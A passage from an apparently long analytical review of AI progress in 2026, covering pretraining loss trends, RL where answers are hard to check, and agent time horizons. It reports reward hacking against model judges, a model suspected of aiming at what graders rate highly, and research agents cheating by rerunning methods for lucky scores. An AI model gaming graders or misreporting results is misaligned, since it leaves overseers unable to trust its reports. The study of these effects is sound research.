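The disagreement matters more for future progress. In the chess experiments, the models with the lowest loss had the highest ceilings after RL, so a laboratory that keeps the same base model should eventually exhaust the ability that RL can draw out of it. OpenAI had shown little sign of reaching that limit by late 2025, when it released GPT-5.2.

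### Anthropic's models in 2026

Both companies' base models improved in 2026, which makes the two sources of progress harder to separate. But in Anthropic's figures, the gain in AECI is not proportional to the drop in loss. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the AECI rose by 4.7. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, and the AECI rose by 4.8.

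A lower loss doesn't always mean a higher score either. The August internal model had a lower loss than Opus 5.5 (0.238 against 0.243) but scored 1.6 points lower. Fable 5.2 had almost the same loss as the internal model but scored 3.6 points higher. These gaps are small, and 机器之心 gives no margins of error. They are about what one would expect if the models had different amounts or versions of post-training.

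Over the longer run, the two measures do move together. Between August and November, the internal models' loss fell by 0.013 and their AECI rose by 10.5 points. The Sonnets had made the same gain over eight months with no change in loss. If post-training had continued at the Sonnets' pace, it would account for about four of the internal models' 10.5 points. The rest would have to come from better pretraining, faster progress in post-training, or both. Anthropic hasn't published enough to determine how much each contributed.

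Ivanov estimates that about half of the progress in open-weight models came from something other than lower loss, a more even split than the o3 comparison suggests. His estimate was similar whether he measured loss on code, web text or other pretraining data, so it doesn't depend on one unusual test set. But he notes that it may not apply to OpenAI or Anthropic.

### Why OpenAI's loss began to fall faster

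Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's losses, leaving out the unreleased internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. 机器之心 reports a range of roughly four to ten times for this speedup.

The loss fell unevenly during the slower period. It fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, then by less than 0.01 over the next two years, from GPT-4 to o3. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, but OpenAI's later models had a higher one until GPT-5.5 matched it 14 months after its release. So part of the steep fall was a return to a level OpenAI had already reached. If we count only record lows, the loss was flat from February 2025 to April 2026 and then fell by 0.115 in about seven months, which is even faster than the steep fall.

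Perhaps the simplest explanation is that OpenAI neglected pretraining and then caught up. For two years reasoning training offered quick gains, so pretraining research could accumulate without going into a released model. When OpenAI used that research, several years' worth of improvements arrived together. This fits with Pachocki's description of a recent avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances, which he writes could conceivably be followed by a similar one as soon as 2027. Raschka likewise says that pretraining never plateaued and was merely boring, while RL got most of the attention.

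Anthropic's curve gives some support to the idea of catching up. Its models' loss fell by about 0.020 a year from Claude 1 to Mythos Preview, and by about 0.043 a year from then to the November internal model. This doubling is probably an overestimate, because the last model was still unreleased while the first two were public. A cause common to the whole industry should have sped up both companies, so the rest of OpenAI's sevenfold increase needs a separate cause, which could be a backlog of unused research.

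AI assistance is a possible common cause. Both companies use their models heavily for research and programming, so better models could now be helping to find better pretraining methods. This is hard to check from outside. METR saw confidential evidence on this question for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of the evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it.

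More compute would also lower the loss. Epoch AI, in an essay written before GPT-4.5 was available, noted that GPT-4 had used about ten times the compute of earlier models, and that every leading model since, except xAI's Grok 3, had used about as much as GPT-4 or less. That would explain why OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat in that period, and a large increase in compute in 2026 would explain why it then fell. OpenAI has not published the training compute for these models. Raschka asks for a chart of loss against training FLOP, which would do more than any other evidence to settle whether compute explains the pattern.

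Finally, some of the acceleration may not be real. Don't Worry About the Vase reports that Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. The blogger doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. OpenAI also changed the tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one split the test code into 5% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have scored about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a clear improvement, the period from 2023 to 2025 would look less flat, and the bend in 2026 would be less sharp. Correcting for the tokenizer couldn't remove the bend, because the models on either side of it came long after the change.

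The test may exaggerate progress because its text is all code. Raschka gives the share of code in the training mix as an example of what developers adjust. A company that trains on more code will lower its loss on code faster than its loss on ordinary prose. That would be useful if the company sells coding agents, but its models' general intelligence wouldn't improve as much.

The backlog seems the most likely explanation for OpenAI's unusually sharp bend, with some help from compute or AI assistance. This is a guess, because all four causes could be at work and we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributed.

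### Why the capability indices show no matching break

The ECI shows no sharp acceleration in what models can do to match the sevenfold acceleration in loss improvement, which suggests that loss does not measure intelligence directly. OpenAI's ECI scores rose by 5.1 points and then by 6.6, a difference that noise alone could produce, though these rises cover only the beginning of the steep period.

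According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR suggested in a December 2026 research note that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens. This could explain why loss breaks from its trend while the ECI and another index, the MCI, don't. METR presents the explanation as a hypothesis, and it reviews research notes less thoroughly than its usual reports.

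The idea makes sense because loss leaves thinking out. A chain of thought doesn't reduce it, as Pachocki points out. The indices, by contrast, score answers that a model gives after writing as much as its settings allow. Imagine a model's score as the sum of two parts, the quality of its immediate predictions and its skill at using more tokens. (These numbers are invented.)

| Period | Gain from better prediction | Gain from better use of tokens | Total gain in the index |
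| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2024–2025 | 2 points a year | 13 points a year | 15 points a year |
| 2026 | 12 points a year | 4 points a year | 16 points a year |

A chart of loss would show a sixfold acceleration here, but a chart of the index would show almost none. The real figures fit the first row well, since o1 and o3 improved a lot while loss did not change. To test the second row, METR or OpenAI would have to measure how much each 2026 model gains from extra tokens. If those gains have shrunk since 2025, RL may have few easy improvements left, and better pretraining may have become the main source of progress. If they haven't, something else must explain the lack of a break in the trend.

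The discrepancy may have simpler explanations. ECI points are arbitrary units, so an acceleration in one measure need not appear at the same size in the other. Loss on code may also improve faster than performance on the dozens of benchmarks behind the index. If some of the bend in loss is an artefact, the discrepancy is smaller than it appears.

### Two accelerations, or one that came twice?

The capability indices also show a break in trend, but it came earlier. According to Epoch AI, the best ECI score grew 90% faster from April 2024 than before. Growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October of that year. Both changes roughly coincide with the first reasoning models and a growing emphasis on RL. OpenAI's loss hardly moved in this period, so better pretraining is an unlikely cause.

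People then noticed a second acceleration, in Anthropic's models from late 2025, and many attributed it to AI agents helping with AI research. The blogger nostalgebraist disputes that in a late 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short notes begun in 2024. According to the comment, the pace of progress roughly doubled once at each company, at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. The frontier as a whole did not double its pace twice, or it would now be moving four times as fast as it originally was. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration, because agents were too weak at the time, so Anthropic's may also be the effect of large-scale RL, which reached Anthropic a year or more later.

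If that is right, better training after pretraining explains both breaks, and two similar events need only one cause. However, Anthropic's pretraining loss began falling roughly twice as fast in 2026, and RL can't lower that loss because developers measure it before RL begins. Delayed RL could explain the break in late 2025 but not the later improvement in pretraining.

Model size may also have contributed. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's AECI scores and treated Mythos as a new and larger family of models than Opus. The scores fitted quite well with a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR's assessment had ruled out a jump with no change in slope, but not this combination. One would expect a single increase in size to produce such a jump. However, the chart has few points, and a line with both a jump and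 a change in slope can fit almost any short series.

Later releases suggest that the benefit of a larger family is modest. Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and two smaller models went through post-training together, and 机器之心 ranks them by the size and strength of their base models, with Fable at the top. Fable 5.2's base had a loss 0.006 lower than Opus 5.5's, and Fable scored two points higher on the AECI. We can't calculate an exponent from this without knowing how much larger Fable is, but two points is less than Anthropic gained between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, when the loss barely changed.

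### Lower loss without larger training runs

The falling loss in the 2026 curves could come from larger models, more text, better data or a better architecture, so it is not enough to establish a return to building bigger models.

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in August 2026 with a loss of 0.248, and Opus 5.5 a month later with a loss of 0.243. If Fable was already the larger line, Opus 5.5 predicted text better than Fable 5.1 despite having a smaller base model. Opus 5.5 also scored 2.8 points higher on the AECI.

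On the day Kaplan's post appeared, Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said that people tend to overestimate the compute behind Anthropic's models, 机器之心 reports. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and many had used far less. Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress now dominates, so a model's loss is a much better guide to its ability than its total training compute.

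An outsider's estimate in *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* puts GPT-4.5's pretraining at about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate assumes that OpenAI ran 100,000 H100 processors for three months at 40% of their peak speed, which OpenAI has never confirmed. If it is about right, GPT-4.5 used at least three times the compute of most 2026 Claude models. GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the AECI, while the Claude models in Anthropic's series that were released from June 2026 onwards scored between 170 and 179.

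McCandlish's statement rules out an enormous increase in compute per run as the main cause of Anthropic's progress, but these models could still be large. By the 6ND rule, 10²⁶ FLOP is enough to train a model with about 900 billion active parameters at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter, or about 94 billion at the 1,900 tokens per parameter of the small Llama 3 model. In either case, a mixture-of-experts model could have several times as many parameters in total.

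For OpenAI, the public figures don't even settle that much. The Chinchilla law gives the increase in scale that would take a model from GPT-4's loss to GPT-6.2 Astra's with no other improvement, but only if one knows the floor, the loss that no amount of training could remove. Pachocki himself lists the unknown floor among the weaknesses of his measure, according to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Here are three guesses, using the repaired Chinchilla exponents and shrinking the size and data penalties equally:

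| Assumed floor | Increase in parameters | Increase in training compute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 2.2× | 5× |
| 0.50 | 3.6× | 12× |
| 0.65 | 11× | 110× |

So the same fall in loss could stand for a model about twice the size or one 11 times the size, even if OpenAI had changed nothing else. It almost certainly did change other things, in which case the increase was smaller. (The exponents also come from ordinary text and may not suit OpenAI's code.)

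Research can require a lot of compute even when each training run uses relatively little. Kaplan says compute may still be the most important resource for AI development, because laboratories need huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and RL. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP in any one run, as long as its research kept getting more productive. Synthetic data also makes the two kinds of progress harder to separate, because when a well-trained model writes or selects text for the next model's pretraining, gains from supervision later appear as a lower pretraining loss.

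Kaplan argues that if the industry limited how low pretraining loss could go, developers would turn to smaller, cheaper base models and apply more RL to them. OpenAI had already done something close to this by choice. The models it released after GPT-4.5 through the end of 2025 had worse loss than GPT-4.5 but better scores, and it did not return to GPT-4.5's level of loss until 2026.

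## What limits progress where answers are hard to check?

Doing more RL on a smaller base model works only if something can score the model's attempts. Nearly all the predictable gains described so far come from mathematics, code and puzzles, where a program does the scoring. No such program exists for judging a legal strategy or choosing which research project to fund.

### What contest mathematics has and other work lacks

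Checking a contest answer costs almost nothing, so a developer can do it millions of times. In an essay from early 2025 on the first reasoning models, Epoch AI contrasts this with a robot arm learning to load a dishwasher, where one attempt can take several minutes. The essay also discusses video editing. The web is full of instructions for operating the software, but hardly anyone has written down how to judge whether a cut looks right, so developers lack examples of that judgment to train a model on. Feedback on a single editing decision is also slow and expensive.

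Experts also have to agree about what counts as good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured this agreement for AI safety research proposals. Ten safety researchers scored 135 proposals, with four researchers reading each one. Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability q. Two researchers then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so an agreement rate of 53% means that q is about 62%. As a rule of thumb, learning from labels this noisy takes 1/(2q − 1)² times as many labels as learning from perfect ones, or about 17 times as many here.

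More labels only help by averaging out random mistakes, though, such as misreading a proposal. They can't settle how much weight novelty deserves. Baig and colleagues read transcripts of the researchers' discussions and attributed 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 23% to different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% to weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently.

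### Learning from easy problems

If people can check only the easy problems in a field, a developer can train a model on those and hope the skill carries over to harder ones. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues found that language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. That year Zhiqing Sun and colleagues trained graders on the easier levels of the MATH benchmark and successfully used them to pick out good solutions at the harder levels.

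Some methods use no answer key. The model answers each question many times, and its most common answer serves as the label. That label is usually right when most of the attempts agree, but it is often wrong when they disagree, and training on a wrong label reinforces the mistake. Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, found that when the attempts disagreed, the model could choose a better label by judging the candidate answers than by counting votes. The advantage peaked at just over five percentage points.

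They therefore trained the model as a judge on problems where its attempts agreed, and had it choose the labels for problems where the attempts disagreed. If no candidate passed, they skipped the problem. Across six reasoning benchmarks, this raised the pass@1 of Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters by an average of 9.8 points over plain voting. On some benchmarks it beat RL that used the correct answers, by up to five points.

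Taking the most common answer is a good substitute for an answer key, but only when answers are short enough for identical ones to be counted. Two hundred drafts of a business plan would all be different, so there would be no most common one. Outside mathematics, the easy cases may also be a different kind of task from the hard ones. For example, people who choose one-week experiments quickly learn whether they chose well, but planning a ten-year research programme may take a different skill.

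### Weak supervisors and strong students

People who train a model that has overtaken them are weak supervisors with a strong student. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation with a small language model in the human's place. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples (making mistakes along the way), and fine-tuned a larger model on the results. They measured the share of the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

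PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the larger model's score after training on correct labels. With a supervisor score of 60%, a student score of 70% and a ceiling of 80%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor exactly, including its errors, would have a PGR of zero.

On standard language tasks, GPT-4 supervised by a model at GPT-2's level recovered about half the gap between its supervisor's performance and what GPT-4 achieves when trained on correct answers. It recovered close to 80% when Burns and colleagues changed the training to let it stick to its own confident answers. But on the task in the study most like uncheckable work, predicting which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, the supervised models typically recovered only about 10%.

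With the same supervisor, larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less of it on chess puzzles. One explanation is that weak labels work when the student already has the relevant knowledge and only has to learn which task to perform. The labels would then elicit existing ability, and a larger model would have more of it to elicit in some fields than in others.

More recent results look much better. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents propose and test ways to train a strong model from a weak one's labels, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic reports that nine agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on a chat dataset after 800 cumulative hours of research, at a cost of about $18,000. But calculating a PGR requires correct labels. The agents relied on those labels to tell which of their ideas worked, and a laboratory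 wouldn't have them for a task whose answers can't be checked.

### Rubrics, model judges and flawed scores

When a question could have many good answers, a developer can write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should do. Another model checks each item, and the reward is the weighted share of items that the answer satisfies. In 2025 Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model this way on medical questions and reported scores up to about 30% higher, in relative terms, than when the reward was a judge's single overall mark. Their medical test also grades answers against rubrics, so the gain is weaker evidence that doctors would prefer the new answers.

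Models used as judges have biases that a model trained on their judgments can learn to exploit. In the *TASTE* experiments, swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question behind it, despite instructions in the rubric not to. When given examples of researchers' past preferences, they often used shortcuts such as checking which techniques a particular researcher liked.

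Even a rare error can do a lot of damage once a developer optimises against the judge. Imagine a judge that gives good answers 8 out of 10 and ordinary ones 5. One answer in ten is good. One in a thousand is worthless but contains something that fools the judge, such as confident invented citations, and gets a 9. The developer samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score:

| Answers sampled | Average score of the chosen answer | Chance that it is good |
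| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5.3 | 10% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 65% |
| 100 | 8.1 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 8.6 | 37% |
| 10,000 | 9.0 | Almost zero |

The score keeps rising with more samples, but true quality peaks at around 44 samples and then falls sharply. A developer who sees only the score (the middle column) has no reason to stop at that point.

RL can produce the same result without such a large sample at once. Once the model happens to use the trick and is rewarded for it, it becomes more likely to use it again. Cobbe and colleagues saw a mild version of the problem when their verifier had more than about 400 solutions to choose from. In 2022 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how the problem develops by treating one large reward model as the truth and optimising against smaller judge models trained on its labels. The true score rose and then fell, and it rose further when the judge was larger.

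Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, suspects something similar in a released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, though this is a commentator's impression rather than a measurement. Mowshowitz writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but has trouble working out what the user wanted, and that it seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly.

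### Rewarding the probability of a known answer

Some tasks that no program can check still come with a reference answer, such as a published proof or a reply that a person wrote. A developer can then let the model reason and measure how probable it finds the reference afterwards. For a problem p, a chain of thought z and a reference answer a*, the reward is:

R = log π(a* | p, z)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the reference. The idea is that good reasoning should make a good answer easier to predict.

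Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared this reward with several alternatives on 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. These are some of the Qwen results on contest problems from MATH and written proofs. Lower perplexity means the model assigns the reference a higher probability.

| Training | Right answers, MATH | Perplexity, MATH | Perplexity, proofs | Length of reasoning on proofs (tokens) |
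| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21% | 8.92 | 3.27 | 226 |
| RL, right or wrong | 56% | 8.25 | | |
| RL, probability | 56% | 5.85 | 3.27 | 225 |
| RL, log-probability | 57% | 1.55 | 2.77 | 5 |
| Imitation, no reasoning | 18% | 1.99 | 2.77 | 5 |

On MATH, all three rewards give about the same share of right answers, at least when the model always takes its most probable next token. (With random sampling, log-probability does worse, at 44% against 55% for right-or-wrong rewards.)

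Plain probability fails on the proofs because the numbers are too small. If a model gives each token of a 200-token proof a probability of 50%, the whole proof has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰. If the model improves to 55% per token, the proof's probability is still only about 10⁻⁵², which gives the algorithm almost nothing to learn from. The natural logarithm of the probability rises from about −139 to −120, which is a large enough change for the algorithm to use.

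So log-probability was the only reward that worked well in every setting. But on the proofs it did no better than imitation, because the model had almost stopped reasoning (last column). Before training, the model tended to give the reference answer a lower probability after a longer chain of thought, so RL pushed it towards short chains. Kwiatkowski and colleagues tried penalising short chains, which preserved the reasoning but made the results worse. They note that an earlier team, using a related reward and about ten times as much training, eventually beat imitation on long answers.

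The measure is also narrow. A model that finds a different valid proof gets little credit, and the perplexity of someone else's proof doesn't measure whether the model can write a correct one. Both models were also small, so the reasoning might persist in larger ones.

### Ten measurable failures and 92 pairs of proposals

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic published two results that look contradictory. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to fix ten alignment failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor, and received a score on three to five benchmarks.

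All ten failures became less common. The improvements held on benchmarks the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues also collected ideas for seven of the failures from 28 experienced safety researchers. After an average of 6.4 hours, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

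Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. The researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 scored methods. The difference may therefore come from feedback as much as from the quality of the ideas.

The agents also needed a good score to optimise. When they worked on a single benchmark, their methods didn't generalise. Even when they worked on several benchmarks, the repaired models got worse at following instructions in all ten cases, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them. The safeguard against lost abilities didn't stop this because its tests were too small to rule out chance. Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 methods, mostly by re-running the same method in the hope of getting a better score by luck.

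Models did much worse at judging research proposals. For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher, after discussion, was strongly confident and had scored the two at least two points apart on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores matched these judgments an estimated 77% of the time. The 19 models matched them between about 41% and 60% of the time, and Fable 5 did best.

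The test is too small to show that larger and generally stronger models gain no research judgment unless they are trained for it, even though Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general agent benchmarks, both scored near chance. With 92 pairs, each score has a margin of about ten points either way, and the best of 19 models guessing at random would score about 60% on average. Fable 5's lead could therefore be luck, although its score rose from 48% to 60% as it thought for longer, and rose by as much in a second format.

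The labels also have problems. Ten people with between six months and four years of experience produced them, spending about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which led to better research. Opus 4.6 wrote all the proposals and helped filter out the weaker ones. The filtering probably removed many of the differences that a model can detect, leaving pairs on which models and people are more likely to disagree.

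Fable 5 got 69% right on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies only about a quarter right on the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs. At least part of the failure therefore seems to come from a tendency to favor whatever follows instructions most closely. Post-training encourages that tendency, so a larger model with the same post-training could easily share it.

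Models do better at research judgment when experiments give them feedback. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had each model design a series of experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems, and a separate coding agent ran them. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computation as the best human expert on each task (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. *TASTE* tests judgment about which project is worth doing, whereas *TasteVal* supplies the project and every experiment returns a result.

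*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how this difference could become dangerous. A laboratory that automates its safety research has to combine many results into one estimate of whether its next model is safe. Some of those results will come from work that people can't judge reliably, so the estimate could be catastrophically wrong even if no agent tried to deceive anyone.

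### Does skill spread from checkable work?

The opposing view is that a large enough model doesn't need supervision in every field. On this view, training on proofs and programs teaches a model to plan, check its work and notice contradictions, which should also help with a legal brief. In Burns and colleagues' language tasks, larger student models performed better when trained on the same weak labels, which offers some support. But Tan and colleagues found that RL on mathematics barely changed scores on code and science. Their largest model had 72 billion parameters, though, and frontier models may transfer more of what they learn.

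Epoch AI's early essay took a middle position, predicting that reasoning models would become superhuman in a narrow range of tasks with plenty of relevant pretraining text and answers that are easy to check. It gave about a 60% chance that an AI would beat top mathematicians at proving arbitrary theorems by the end of 2027. It also predicted that some of this ability would carry over to legal writing, theoretical research and financial modelling, where people can often recognise good work even if they can't define it. But it predicted that progress on most economically valuable tasks would be slower, and that agents able to operate a computer reliably would arrive much later than good reasoners.

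The mathematical part of the forecast is ahead of schedule. In 2026 AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, although nobody has run the exact contest that Epoch AI described. The predicted lag has also appeared. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's capability index, on real tasks from the organisation's work. None met the standard it sets for an employee. METR's much shorter time horizons for operating a computer by sight also fit the forecast.

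We would expect this lag if supervision were the limit, but it could have other causes. Epoch AI thought that full automation would also need breakthroughs in long-term memory, autonomy, robotics and the handling of images and sound. A more direct test would be to give models of several sizes the same RL on mathematics and code, then have experts compare their work on tasks with no automatic check, without knowing which model produced it. If the larger models improved as much on those tasks as on the checkable ones, size would be making up for the missing supervision.

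## What do these findings imply for automating long and difficult work?

Difficult work is usually also long. A model can fail because some part is beyond its ability, or because it makes a mistake somewhere in a sequence of parts that it can do individually. Reasoning benchmarks mostly measure ability on the parts. Forecasting automation also requires knowing how quickly the success rate falls as the work gets longer, and whether a larger model or better training would slow that decline.

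### Easy steps, many times over

The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues isolates length, because the models only had to carry out a plan. The compounding formula gives the length of task that a model finishes half the time:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed at 50% success |
| --- | --- |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.75% | 277 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

An increase in accuracy from 99% to 99.5% is barely visible on a short test, but it doubles the length of task the model can finish. The next doubling requires a gain only half as large. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while the length of task the model can finish keeps growing exponentially, which is the "illusion" in the paper's title.

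Larger models stayed accurate for more turns partly because they handled long inputs better. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when their history contained no mistakes. Thinking before answering stopped earlier mistakes from causing new ones, but increasing model size didn't.

Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons why thinking helps. RL may make a model aim for the right answer instead of continuing a pattern, and each turn may get a fresh start because the software deletes earlier chains of thought. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that don't think, which supports the second explanation, and it requires no extra parameters or training. Telling models to check their own answers helped less.

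The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, neither DeepSeek-V3 nor Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, could do more than six. R1, which has the same base and size as V3, did over 100. GPT-5 did 2,176, five times as many as the next best model, Claude Sonnet 4. So at a fixed size, training a model to reason and letting it write its reasoning down multiplied the length of task it could complete in one turn by at least 17.

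This task is very artificial, and a spreadsheet would do it perfectly. Sinha and colleagues call success on it necessary but not sufficient for real work. But they also found models repeating their own errors in more realistic agent tests, such as shopping on a simulated website.

### Do agents have a half-life?

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same reasoning to time. If an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task (measured in human working time), its success rate decays like a radioactive element, and its 50% time horizon is its half-life:

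chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the half-life. For an agent with a ten-hour half-life, the formula gives:

| Success rate required | Longest task | Wait until ten-hour tasks reach that rate, if horizons double every 7 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 10 hours | None |
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 11 months |
| 90% | 1.5 hours | 19 months |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 3.6 years |
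| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 5.5 years |

If this is right, an employer who can accept only one failure in a hundred has to wait years longer than one who can accept failure half the time. The extra wait is about two years even if horizons double every four months.

But success rates don't seem to fall quite as the formula predicts. It puts the 80% horizon at about a third of the 50% horizon, while METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found it was between a sixth and a quarter. Agents fail more often than the formula implies on short tasks and less often on long ones. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Ord had concluded instead by 2026 that an agent's failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

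We would expect a declining failure rate if agents notice and fix their mistakes, and there is direct evidence that they have become better at this. METR's staff read 31 failed runs by a GPT-4 model from 2023 and 32 by a later model. The later model was much better at adapting after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 tended to repeat failed actions. The later model still struggled when it got no feedback on whether an action had worked, or when it had to seek out information.

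People's success rate falls even more slowly as tasks get longer. Zhao cites fits by Hamilton suggesting that if a person and a recent model each finish 80% of one-hour tasks, the person would finish about 59% of ten-hour tasks and the model between 17% and 41%. A constant failure rate would give 11%.

Zhao shows that none of these curves can establish what happens within a task. Suppose half of all tasks, at every length, have a half-life of one hour for some agent, and the other half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent's failure rate is constant within each task. Yet average success falls by 22% between one-hour and two-hour tasks, and by only about 7% per extra hour between eight and 16 hours, because nearly all the successes at those lengths come from the easier tasks. The average alone would suggest that the agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on.

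Repeated runs suggest that differences between tasks matter a great deal, and that an agent's consistent failure on a task isn't just bad luck. In METR's data, when one agent attempted the same task repeatedly, all its runs had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

In four experiments on two open reasoning models, Zhao also found that steps get harder when they are part of a longer task. Doubling the number of steps requested lowered accuracy on the first half, even though both versions included those steps. Longer lists in the prompt seemed to account for the largest part of the effect. The compounding formula therefore underestimates success where agents repair their mistakes and overestimates it where length itself causes more mistakes. More important for automation, length is only a rough guide to which tasks an agent can do.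 Making every step slightly more reliable helps on tasks that an agent sometimes completes, but may not help on tasks it never completes.

### How long the horizons are now

In January 2026 the longest 50% horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, reached about 12 hours. The 95% confidence interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks that long and the model solved most of them. In May METR added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable. The best 80% horizon reached three hours in April, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

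METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), tested models on work that depends heavily on judgment as well as on longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that models designed new AI evaluations and that METR's staff judged none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

The horizons are uncertain even where METR has enough tasks. According to METR, which tasks happen to be in the suite can move an estimate by a factor of two in either direction. Fitting other reasonable curves lowers recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raises 80% horizons by up to 100%. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) finds that a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, and that counting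 people's failed attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time is much firmer, and moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis. If horizons double every four months, being wrong by a factor of 2.3 about today's level changes the date of a forecast by only five months. (ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time.)

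### What has kept the trend going?

Greenblatt (2025) estimates in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. Larger pretraining runs don't explain this speed-up well. Greenblatt notes that several runs much bigger than GPT-4's, along with large increases in RL, had not produced a very large jump. OpenAI's pretraining loss also barely changed for most of that period.

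More RL fits the timing better, but RL could grow so quickly only while it was a small part of the total. Using ten times as much RL raises a laboratory's training compute by 9% if RL was 1% of the total, but multiplies it by 5.5 if RL was half. Lambert says RL is now a large share of the total. Many people expected a slowdown at this point for this reason, but the growth figures for 2026 don't show one yet.

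Better training data could have helped in both pretraining and RL. Patel and Han found that six years of improvements in pretraining text helped small models as much as 12 times the compute. In RL, developers can write a larger and more varied set of software tasks with automatic tests, and such tasks closely resemble those in METR's suite. Training on them would make horizons grow faster on the suite than in ordinary jobs. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored automatically.

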